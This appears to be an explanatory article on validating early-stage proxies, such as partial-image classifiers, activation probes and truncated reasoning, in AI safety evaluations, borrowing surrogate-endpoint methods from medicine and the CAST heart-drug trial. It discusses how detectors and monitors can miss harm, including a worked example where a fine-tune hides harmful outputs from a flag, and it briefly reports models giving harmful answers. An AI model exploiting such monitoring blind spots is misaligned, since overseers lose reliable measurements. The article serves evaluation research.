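# Validating intermediate-step proxies in safety evaluations of iterative generative models

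## What an intermediate-step proxy is and why evaluators use one

An intermediate-step proxy is a quantity that an evaluator computes before a generative model has finished its output and uses in place of a property of the finished output. Image generators, chatbots and software agents produce their output over many steps, so evaluators can compute a proxy at many points. Evaluators use these proxies to block unsafe outputs, to compare the safety of two models, and to trace an output back to the training data behind it.

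*FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical case, a content filter for image generators that checks a picture while it is still forming. The generators take 50 steps to turn random noise into an image. At a few chosen steps, the filter converts the unfinished image into a rough sketch, smooths out the finest noise, and passes the sketch to a neural network, which returns a probability that the finished image will be "not safe for work". If the probability reaches a threshold (normally 0.5), generation stops and the user gets no image. In the main test, which used sketches from step 20, the filter caught 88% of the unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 3, which had supplied some of the training data. It caught 66% of those from SDXL, which the researchers had held out of training.

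S denotes the proxy, here the classifier's score at step 20. Y is the final outcome, meaning the property of the finished output that the evaluation is about, here whether the image is unsafe. Z is an intervention whose effect on safety is in question, such as a safety fine-tune (extra training meant to reduce harmful outputs), a filter, a new sampling method, or the removal of some training data. Early stopping prevents anyone from observing Y for a blocked image, because the image is never finished and nobody can check whether it would have been harmless. Yang and colleagues could count the errors only because they had stored complete 50-step runs and labelled the last image of each.

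### Three places to measure

Those images come from diffusion models, which rest on two processes that Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out in detail. The forward process needs no learning. It takes a training image x₀ and mixes in random noise until almost nothing else remains. At diffusion time t the noisy version is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises to its maximum, T. The reverse process is the part that the model has to learn. A neural network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise, and training shrinks the squared error of that estimate. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = T, removes part of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise (in the original method), and repeats until t = 0. Diffusion time therefore runs down during generation,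 while "step 20 of 50" counts up from the start. With T = 50, step 20 is t = 30, and 30 steps remain.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image at any step, by subtracting the estimated noise from xₜ and rescaling. Many different images could have produced the same noisy state, and a network trained on squared error can at best return their average, so early estimates are blurry. Lai and colleagues describe the early steps as setting the global structure of a picture and the later ones as adding fine detail. A proxy from an early step therefore has more relevant information when an image's composition makes it unsafe than when a detail does.

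Many generators run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. An encoder compresses training images into a smaller grid of numbers, diffusion takes place on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Anyone who wants to look at an unfinished latent has to decode it first. Yang and colleagues found the full decoder too slow to run repeatedly, so they replaced it with a linear map fitted on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images.

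Language models instead generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token normally stays where it is, whereas every step overwrites a noisy latent, so harmful words in half an answer will still be there in the whole one. The output so far is called a partial trajectory: half an answer, the opening of a chain of reasoning, or the first few actions of an agent, which is a model that can run programs or send messages. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models harmful requests, cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left. They then tried to predict whether the answer would be safe, meaning a refusal.

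Evaluators can also measure inside a single pass through the network. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations at one layer, before the last layer has produced anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages over the tokens of the prompt, and compares the result with a threshold.

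One proxy can combine a layer and a step, since layers mark depth in the network and steps mark progress through generation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, took activations from one layer of an image generator at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. On SDXL, with the same limit on false alarms, their detector caught 74% of prompts for nudity using the earliest layer they examined and 98% using a layer in the middle of the network.

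### Why evaluators do not simply wait

The most obvious reason to use an intermediate-step proxy is to save time and computation. When Li and colleagues stopped generating flagged images after step 15, generation time fell by 61 to 72% on five generators. On the slowest, Z-Image, it fell from 62 seconds to 23. The saving applies only to flagged requests, so a service that receives few unsafe requests gains little. Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues achieved accuracy comparable to a language model monitor's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

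An early check can also stop harm before it happens, though this matters more in some systems than in others. An image service can filter the finished picture and withhold it, so a blocked picture never reaches the user whether the check runs early or late. But a chatbot that streams its answer shows the user the first half before it has generated the second, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

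Harmful outputs can also be rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million risk per query leads to an average of one harmful output a day.

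A score computed partway through generation gives a number on every run, including those that end harmlessly, so it may detect a change in risk long before evaluators have collected enough bad outputs to count. But because bad outputs are rare, evaluators also have few to check the score against. Angell and colleagues avoided the need for a proxy by using importance sampling. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, graded the finished answers, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

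Some outputs are hard to grade even when they are complete. Yang and colleagues concede that "not safe for work" is often subjective and depends on context. A vision-language model labelled their training images and people labelled the test images, and the two may well disagree on borderline cases. A score that comes out the same way every time is attractive here. This is probably the weakest reason to use a proxy, because a consistent proxy can still be wrong, and the only way to check it is to compare it with the grades that were hard to get.

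### Three uses that need different evidence

Whether a proxy is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that AI evaluations in general need stronger evidence when there is a wider gap between what is measured and what is claimed. High accuracy on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Proxies from intermediate steps support claims about single cases, interventions and causes, and a proxy can be valid for one of these and useless for another.

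Predicting a single case means judging whether a particular image, now at step 20, will turn out unsafe. The relevant evidence is the individual-level association, which is how well S predicts Y from case to case. Researchers usually report it as two rates. The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a TPR means little without the FPR. Li and colleagues set every detector's threshold to flag about 5% of safe prompts and then compared the TPRs. Their own detector's TPR averaged 94.5%.

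Precision, the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, depends on how common unsafe cases are as well as on these two rates. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, precision would be about 95%. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, the detector would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful requests in every 10,000, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six flagged requests would be harmless.

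Now suppose that a developer fine-tunes the generator and wants to know whether it has become safer. It is tempting to run the step-20 classifier on both versions and compare how often it fires. If p is the true share of unsafe images, then

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and a fall in the share flagged reliably shows a fall in p only if the two error rates are the same for both versions. They need not be. Say that 10% of images are unsafe, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%, so that the classifier flags 13.5% of images. If the fine-tune changes how unsafe images look at step 20 without making them any rarer, and the TPR drops to 40%, the share flagged falls to 8.5%. The developer would report that the problem had shrunk by more than a third when p had not moved at all. The formula also allows the opposite case: a detector too unreliable to judge any one image can still compare two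 models fairly, provided that it errs at the same rates on both.

The developer needs evidence of trial-level association, which is how well an intervention's effect on S predicts its effect on Y across many interventions. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which clinical trials measure in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

Attribution asks which training images contributed to a picture, and how much. Y is then how much the output would change if those images were removed and the model retrained, which takes far too much computation to do for every picture. Data attribution methods can compute a substitute from the model's errors at individual denoising steps. This has some mathematical basis, since Lai and colleagues show that the denoising errors, suitably weighted and summed over all steps, combine with two other terms to give a bound on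 the probability that the model assigns to an image. But the bound may be loose, and the error at one step is only one term in the sum. A detector's TPR does not help here either, because a feature can predict an unsafe image very well without showing which training images caused it. The direct check is to retrain on subsets of the data and see whether the predicted changes occur.

### Saying exactly what Y is

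Detectors that look alike often predict different outcomes. Yang and colleagues labelled finished images, so their Y is an unsafe image. Li and colleagues set out to flag risky inputs "regardless of attack success", so their Y is an unsafe prompt. Kramár and colleagues also monitored only inputs, looking for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Suppose someone writes a prompt to get around a generator's safeguards, but it would have produced only a harmless blur. Flagging this prompt is a true positive if Y is an unsafe prompt, but a false positive if Y is an unsafe image. The 94.5% from Li and colleagues and the 88% from Yang and colleagues are therefore not directly comparable.

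For text models, evaluators also need to specify whether Y covers the reasoning, the answer or both. Otherwise, they cannot score two cases in *Chain of Risk* (2026). In one, the model explored unsafe operational details in its reasoning before refusing the request in its answer. In the other, the model treated the request as fictional game content and its reasoning looked fairly benign, but its answer contained usable harmful recipes. If the reasoning is truncated, evaluators also need to specify which answer they mean, because the answer a model gives when cut off at the fifth sentence may differ from the one it would have given after finishing.

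An unsafe image or answer is itself only a proxy for real-world harm. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into test prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a score. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. About 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which count minor and severe failures equally. The reviewers also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because the relationship between the scale and real outcomes is unknown.

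A proxy taken at step 20 adds one more link to this chain, from a partly generated image to a human label on the finished one. The 88% on Stable Diffusion 3 measures only that link. It does not measure how often such images go on to harm anyone, and a more accurate classifier at step 20 would not measure that either.

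## The criteria medicine uses to accept a surrogate endpoint

Regulators in the United States use the definition of a surrogate endpoint in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), which requires strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. The working group treats correlation between the surrogate and the clinical outcome across patients as necessary but not sufficient. It cites drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a strong predictor of sudden death, but raised mortality. Since 1989, statisticians have proposed several ways to state and test the requirement that effects on the surrogate predict clinical benefit. These methods can be applied to generative models once each medical term has a counterpart.

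| In medicine | In an evaluation of a generative model |
|---|---|
| A patient | A prompt with a random seed (the number that fixes the sampler's random choices) |
| A treatment or a control | The model with the intervention (Z = 1) or without it (Z = 0) |
| The surrogate S, such as blood pressure | A flag or score computed before generation ends |
| The target outcome Y, such as a stroke | Whether the finished output is harmful |
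| A trial | A comparison of a model with and without one intervention |
| A meta-analysis of trials | A set of such comparisons covering many interventions |

The analogy between clinical trials and model evaluations is imperfect because a patient in a trial usually gets either the drug or the placebo, while an evaluator can run the same prompt and seed through both versions of a model.

### An invented example

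Suppose a developer runs 1,000 generations before a safety fine-tune and 1,000 after it, using the same prompts and seeds. A detector flags some of the generations partway through, and people label every finished output.

| | Generations | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, flagged | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Before, not flagged | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| After, flagged | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After, not flagged | 900 | 270 | 30% |

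Flags fall by 75%. A developer who had labelled outputs only before the fine-tune would assume that 80% of flagged outputs and 5% of unflagged ones are still harmful, and would estimate 100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.05 = 125 harmful outputs, down from 350. The true number is 80 flagged + 270 unflagged = 350, so the fine-tune has not reduced the number of harmful outputs.

The detector's true positive rate fell from 91% (320 of 350) to 23% (80 of 350). Spot checks of flagged outputs would not have revealed the change, because 80% of those outputs are harmful in each version.

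### Prentice's criteria

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, credit the biostatistician Ross Prentice with the pioneering work, published in 1989. Prentice wanted a surrogate to support one inference: if a treatment changes S, it also changes Y. The treatment must affect S, S must predict Y, and the risk at a given value of S must be the same with and without the treatment:

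P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), or in symbols, Y ⊥ Z | S

In words, once S is known, learning which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the prediction of Y. For a yes/no surrogate and a yes/no outcome, the effect on Y then follows from the effect on S:

effect on Y = [P(Y=1 | S=1) − P(Y=1 | S=0)] × [P(S=1 | Z=1) − P(S=1 | Z=0)]

With the developer's numbers, this is (0.80 − 0.05) × (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.225, or 225 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000. The fine-tune changes the flags, and flags predict harm in both versions of the model. However, the condition Y ⊥ Z | S fails, only among the unflagged outputs, where the risk of harm rises from 5% to 30%. With 900 unflagged outputs per 1,000, that rise adds 900 × 0.25 = 225 harmful outputs and cancels the entire predicted reduction.

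A surrogate that meets Prentice's condition can still hide harm to individuals, because the condition concerns only population averages. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the condition holds exactly, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and the chance of a good outcome rises by 3 percentage points on average. Yet 23.5% of individuals do worse with the treatment than without. A fine-tune could likewise make a model slightly safer overall while turning many harmless outputs into harmful ones.

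### The objection that the condition almost never holds

Read strictly, Y ⊥ Z | S requires every effect of the treatment on the outcome to show up in S, but most treatments act by more than one route. Coarse measurement also breaks the condition. If a fine-tune makes images less violent but a yes/no flag registers only part of that change, images with the same flag will still differ in risk before and after the fine-tune. Data also cannot prove that the condition holds, because a study may be too small to detect a difference in risk, and a large enough one will nearly always detect some difference. Manyara and colleagues call the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

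One reply is that a small violation does limited damage, and that the damage is easy to calculate. If the developer predicts harm from the old risks, the error in the predicted effect is

Σₛ P(S=s | Z=1) × [P(Y=1 | S=s, Z=1) − P(Y=1 | S=s, Z=0)]

In the example this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the risk among unflagged outputs had risen only from 5% to 10%, the fine-tuned model would have produced 170 harmful outputs instead of the predicted 125. The prediction would have been wrong, but the fine-tune would still have halved the harm. The break-even point is 30%, so a developer who wants to know whether harm fell at all only has to show that the risk among unflagged outputs stayed below that, which is much easier than showing that it stayed at 5%. This reply is stronger for generative models than for medicine, because a developer can finish and label a sample of unflagged outputs within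 days, while a trial that relies on a surrogate often ends before enough patients have died to check it.

Prentice's condition also holds by construction in a few cases. In a basic diffusion sampler, each step depends only on the current latent, the prompt and fresh noise. If an intervention alters only the first 20 steps, it affects the image only through the latent at step 20, so for a given prompt that latent satisfies the condition exactly. A single score computed from the latent generally does not satisfy it, and neither does the latent itself if the intervention is an ordinary fine-tune, because that also changes the remaining steps. A similar case arises in medicine when the biomarker is the disease itself. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group gives the example of hepatitis C, where undetectable virus 12 weeks after treatment is a surrogate validated by observational studies.

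Most statisticians have replied by giving up the all-or-nothing condition and measuring how closely a surrogate approaches it.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, trace the first such measure to a 1992 paper by Freedman and colleagues. It needs two regressions. The first predicts Y from Z alone and gives the total treatment effect, β. The second predicts Y from Z and S together and gives the effect that remains after adjustment for S, written β_S. Then

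proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β

If nothing remains after adjustment, the proportion is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, it is 0.

The proportion explained has β as its denominator, so it is reliable only when the treatment has a large and precisely estimated effect on Y. In the developer's example β is zero and the proportion is undefined. Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model had produced 345 harmful outputs rather than 350, with the whole reduction among unflagged outputs. Linear regression then gives β = −0.005 and β_S = 0.200, so the proportion explained is 41. With 355 harmful outputs it is about −41. Neither value lies between 0 and 1, as a proportion must, and the two cases differ by only ten outputs in a thousand.

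It also shares a weakness with Prentice's condition. Both compare treated and untreated cases with the same S, even though the treatment helped determine S. The 900 unflagged generations after the fine-tune are not comparable to the 600 before it, because at least 300 of them were previously flagged.

### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin addressed this problem in 2002 by classifying patients according to two values of the surrogate: S(0), the value a patient would have without the treatment, and S(1), the value with it. The treatment cannot move a patient from one of these groups, called principal strata, to another. As Ma and colleagues state the criterion, patients whose surrogate would be the same either way must have the same distribution of outcomes either way:

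P(Y(1)=1 | S(0)=S(1)=s) = P(Y(0)=1 | S(0)=S(1)=s), for every s

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment. The criterion is based on causal necessity, meaning that if a treatment does not change S, it should not change Y either.

In most trials nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same patient, so researchers have to rely on assumptions to estimate who belongs in which stratum. The developer can observe both by reusing the prompt and the seed. (The pairing means less if the intervention changes how the sampler uses its random numbers.) One possible result, consistent with all the totals above, is this:

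| Stratum | Generations | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged only before | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Never flagged | 600 | 30 | 30 |

Here the fine-tune has hidden harmful outputs from the detector without making any of them safe. The criterion still holds exactly, because the number of harmful outputs does not change in either stratum where the flag stays the same. Causal necessity requires that Y change only when S changes, but it allows S to change without affecting Y. Manyara and colleagues list a second requirement under this approach, that S must predict Y well in a future study that measures only S, and the flags fail it.

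The same totals could also arise if only 15 of the 300 generations that lost their flags are still harmful, while harmful outputs among the never-flagged have risen from 30 to 255. The criterion then fails, because the fine-tune removed most of the harm the detector could detect but created new harm elsewhere. A developer would need paired runs to distinguish this case, which calls for a better fine-tune, from the first, which calls for a better detector.

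Ma and colleagues also discuss a stricter criterion, which requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate S. The surrogate paradox can still occur when this criterion is met: the treatment improves S, and higher S is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the average outcome worse.

### Comparing effects across trials

The criteria so far can all be applied to a single trial, which leaves open whether a surrogate that worked for one drug will work for the next. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 to answer that question directly with a meta-analysis, using the trial as the unit of analysis. Stijven and Gilbert call this approach the gold standard. For each trial j, researchers estimate two effects:

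αⱼ = E[S | Z=1] − E[S | Z=0] and βⱼ = E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]

They then fit a line through the trials, βⱼ = γ₀ + γ₁αⱼ + error. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βⱼ that αⱼ accounts for. The individual-level R² measures how closely S and Y are associated among patients within a trial, after adjusting for treatment. In the developer's example, α = −0.30 and β = 0 give only one point on the graph. A million more generations would make the estimate of that point more precise without adding another.

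In kidney disease, one surrogate predicts treatment effects on the target outcome unusually well. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reviews meta-analyses of 66 randomised trials. The surrogate was the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity over three years, and the target outcome was mostly kidney failure or a severe loss of function. The trial-level R² was 0.97, with a 95% credible interval from 0.82 to 1.00. The intercept was close to zero (−0.04 on a logarithmic scale), so treatments that had no effect on the surrogate had little effect on the outcome, which is the trial-level counterpart of causal necessity.

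Leukaemia shows how far patient-level and trial-level correlations can diverge. Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues (2024), in *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, tested whether the time patients live without their disease progressing can stand in for how long they live. They report a patient-level correlation above 0.9 but a correlation between treatment effects of only 0.75 (R² = 0.56). The first figure makes the surrogate look better than it is, because it compares estimated survival rates across studies. In a model fitted to individual patients, the association depended on the treatment, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for newer targeted drugs and 0.52 for older chemotherapy-based treatments.

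When the trial-level association is imperfect, a large enough effect on S can still imply an effect on Y. The surrogate threshold effect (STE) is the smallest effect on S for which the prediction interval for the effect on Y excludes zero. If, in past fine-tunes, the share of harmful outputs fell on average by half as much as the share of flagged outputs, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 8 percentage points, the STE would be a 16-point fall in flagged outputs. That predicts an 8-point fall in harmful outputs, with an interval that just reaches zero.

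The developer's fine-tune cut flags by 30 points, well beyond that threshold, but did not reduce harm. An STE calculated from past interventions is little help in judging one that works differently. As Stijven and Gilbert explain, the method assumes that the available trials are a random sample from some population of trials, and its conclusions hold only within that population. Their example of such a population is the set of large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. A surrogate that performs well in that population may fail for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against a new variant. Similarly, twenty fine-tunes that train a model to refuse harmful requests would be weak evidence about a new sampler.

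The standard version of this method handles a single-number surrogate, while an intermediate state may contain thousands of numbers. Stijven and Gilbert address this with a surrogate index, a regression that predicts Y from a complex surrogate and the patient's baseline characteristics. Researchers then treat the prediction as S and test it across trials. The step-20 score in *FlowGuard* is a similar quantity. Under certain conditions, the true index has the highest trial-level association of any one-number summary, but it may still be a poor surrogate, so it needs the same testing as any other.

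### Levels of evidence and cut-offs

Health technology assessment (HTA) agencies, which advise health systems on whether to pay for a treatment, sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels. Taylor and colleagues describe these levels below, and each has a counterpart for generative models.

| Level | Evidence in medicine | Counterpart for a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | S lies on a biologically plausible path to Y | A reason to expect the connection, such as early denoising steps setting an image's composition |
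| 2 | S and Y are associated among patients | A detector's accuracy on individual generations |
| 1 (strongest) | Treatment effects on S and Y are associated in randomised trials | Effects on S and Y that move together across many interventions |

*FlowGuard*'s 88% detection rate on Stable Diffusion 3 is level 2 evidence. It cannot become level 1 evidence by rising to 99%.

Manyara and colleagues contrast the evidence for surrogates used in two trials. One trial team justified using a hormone level by citing observational studies in which patients with high levels died more often, and Manyara and colleagues judge this inadequate. For the other trial's surrogate, blood pressure, they point to a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in pressure went with larger reductions in strokes and deaths. But the benefits differed between classes of drug,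 and this trial was testing a procedure on the nerves of the kidney, for which nobody had established the link. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drug.

The best-known numerical cut-offs come from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments for the country's health system. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) classes a correlation between treatment effects as high at 0.85 or more and low at 0.7 or less. A correlation between those values leaves the surrogate's validity unclear. A high correlation proves that the surrogate is valid, and a low one proves that it is not, but only if the validation study is highly reliable. IQWiG rated the reliability of the colon and breast cancer studies it reviewed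 as low.

Researchers disagree about whether these cut-offs apply to the estimated correlation or to its confidence limits. The main text of the summary gives them for the correlation itself, and Simon and colleagues applied them that way. But a footnote defines a correlation as not high if its lower confidence limit is below 0.85, and the legally binding German version, IQWiG's *Aussagekraft von Surrogatendpunkten in der Onkologie* (2011), includes the same definition in its main text. Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues, in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect*, therefore count a correlation as high only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.85, and as low only if the whole interval lies below 0.7. The footnote supports their reading of the upper cut-off, but the summary attaches no confidence limit to the lower one.

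The choice makes a large difference because the interval's width depends on the number of trials, not the number of patients. By the standard formula (Fisher's transformation), the lower limit exceeds 0.85 only if the observed correlation is at least about 0.99 with five trials, 0.93 with 25, or 0.90 with 100. Simon and colleagues report an interval of 0.74 to 0.76 around their correlation of 0.75, which is what the formula gives if the sample size is their 8,065 patients. If the sample size is their 21 treatment comparisons, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.89. An evaluator who generated 10,000 images for each of five fine-tunes could easily make the same mistake by counting images instead of fine-tunes.

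Gillhaus and colleagues argue that the strict reading is almost impossible to satisfy. In their simulations, a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.9 passed less than 6% of the time with five trials. An 80% chance of passing required a true correlation of 0.95 and at least 25 trials. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, found that the STE route succeeds more often but still had only about a 40% chance with five trials of 1,000 patients each and a 30% reduction in the rate of both events. Several of these researchers work for Pfizer or Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but the arithmetic is sound. Five trials are too few to establish a high correlation, which is as much a reason to withhold judgement as to relax the standard.

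In unclear cases, IQWiG compares the STE with the confidence interval for the new treatment's effect on S. If the validation studies are highly reliable and the correlation is medium, the result can count as proof of an effect on the target outcome when the whole 95% interval exceeds the STE. If only the 80% interval does, the result can count as an "indication", one grade lower. Less reliable validation studies lower these grades.

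None of these numbers marks a natural boundary. A correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation in treatment effects on Y unexplained (R² is about 0.72). In its section on surrogates, IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) gives no numerical cut-off and acknowledges that no generally accepted criterion exists. Taylor and colleagues also find no international consensus on a minimum.

### How often anyone supplies the evidence

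Agencies have published this guidance for years, and companies often do not follow it. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, examined cancer drug appraisals that NICE, the agency for England and Wales, published between February 2022 and May 2023. Of the 47 appraisals with documents available, 18 used surrogate endpoints, 37 in all. The support for them was as follows:

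| Evidence offered | Surrogate endpoints |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

More than half rested on opinion or no evidence. The appraisals reported a measure of association for only six of the 37, and quantified how an effect on the surrogate translates into an effect on the final outcome for only two. In one of those two, the STE was a hazard ratio of 0.77 for cancer recurrence or death, meaning a 23% lower rate, and the drug achieved 0.57. NICE recommended the treatment for general use in 15 of the 18 appraisals and for a special cancer fund in two more, so missing validation seldom prevented a recommendation. The review may have missed some cases because its first screen kept only appraisals whose documents contained the word "surrogate" or "surrogacy".

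Surrogate endpoints often do poorly when researchers test them. Manyara and colleagues cite a systematic review of cancer trials that examined how closely treatment effects on surrogates correlated with treatment effects on overall survival. The correlation was 0.7 or less for 52% of the surrogates and reached 0.85 for only 23%.

Two checklists from 2024 are meant to make such gaps visible. CONSORT-Surrogate has 11 items for reports of finished trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) presents nine items for the plans that researchers write beforehand. Neither checklist prescribes a validation method or a cut-off. Researchers who follow CONSORT-Surrogate state in the abstract that the primary outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They explain why they used it, give the evidence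 for its validity or state that there is none, and say whether that evidence covers the treatment and population in their trial. They also discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms, and describe any plans to check the result against the target outcome.

A developer could report the invented fine-tune in the same way, stating in the abstract that flags fell by 75%, that flags are a surrogate for harmful finished outputs, and that nobody has tested whether fine-tunes that reduce flags also reduce harm. Researchers should also state whether they told participants, before enrolment, that the trial would measure a surrogate, an item with no obvious counterpart for a model. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that reported this well, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol as an example.

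## Clinical cases where a trusted surrogate misled

The best-documented failure of a surrogate involves the heart drugs that the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group cites as a warning. Doctors in the United States prescribed them for years because they suppressed extra heartbeats, before a large trial measured their effect on deaths. Other trusted surrogates have since failed for different reasons.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

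A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. The left ventricle, which pumps blood to the body, may then contract before it has filled. These extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills the patient without a shock. Heart attack survivors with many extra beats died suddenly more often than other survivors. Several drugs could suppress the beats, so many doctors concluded that the drugs would save lives.

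Some experts had doubts about treating extra heartbeats. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history, which he assumes is correct. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and drug companies then held a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or extra beats. Most speakers favoured extra beats, and the agency agreed, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, report that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year came to receive encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs used to suppress extra beats.

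The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 at 27 centres. According to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Their ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pushes out with each beat, had to be below 55%, or below 40% if the heart attack was more than 90 days old.

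Before randomisation, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats decreased. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 (75%) had responded and been randomised to a drug or placebo. This design favoured the surrogate, because the drugs had already improved S in every randomised patient. A bad result therefore could not mean that the drugs had failed to suppress the beats.

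In April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs had died. Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals from the final analysis as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. They break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
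|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Wiki Journal Club gives the ratio of the two death rates as 2.38 (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.57), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Many accounts quote a ratio of 2.5, which comes from the interim count of 56 deaths among 730 patients against 22 among 725. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, which is too high for either count.

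The two groups had similar rates of milder problems (fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances), so the drugs could easily have appeared both effective and safe in a trial too small to compare deaths.

The investigators could not explain the deaths. A common explanation since then is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. Where tissue is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and excite the muscle again, starting the kind of arrhythmia the drugs were meant to prevent. Extra beats may also be more a sign of damage than a cause of death. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of the interim results, notes that patients on placebo died of arrhythmia about as often as heart attack survivors without ventricular arrhythmias had in earlier trials. That would make sense if the beats themselves did little harm, but screening patients before randomisation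 might also explain it.

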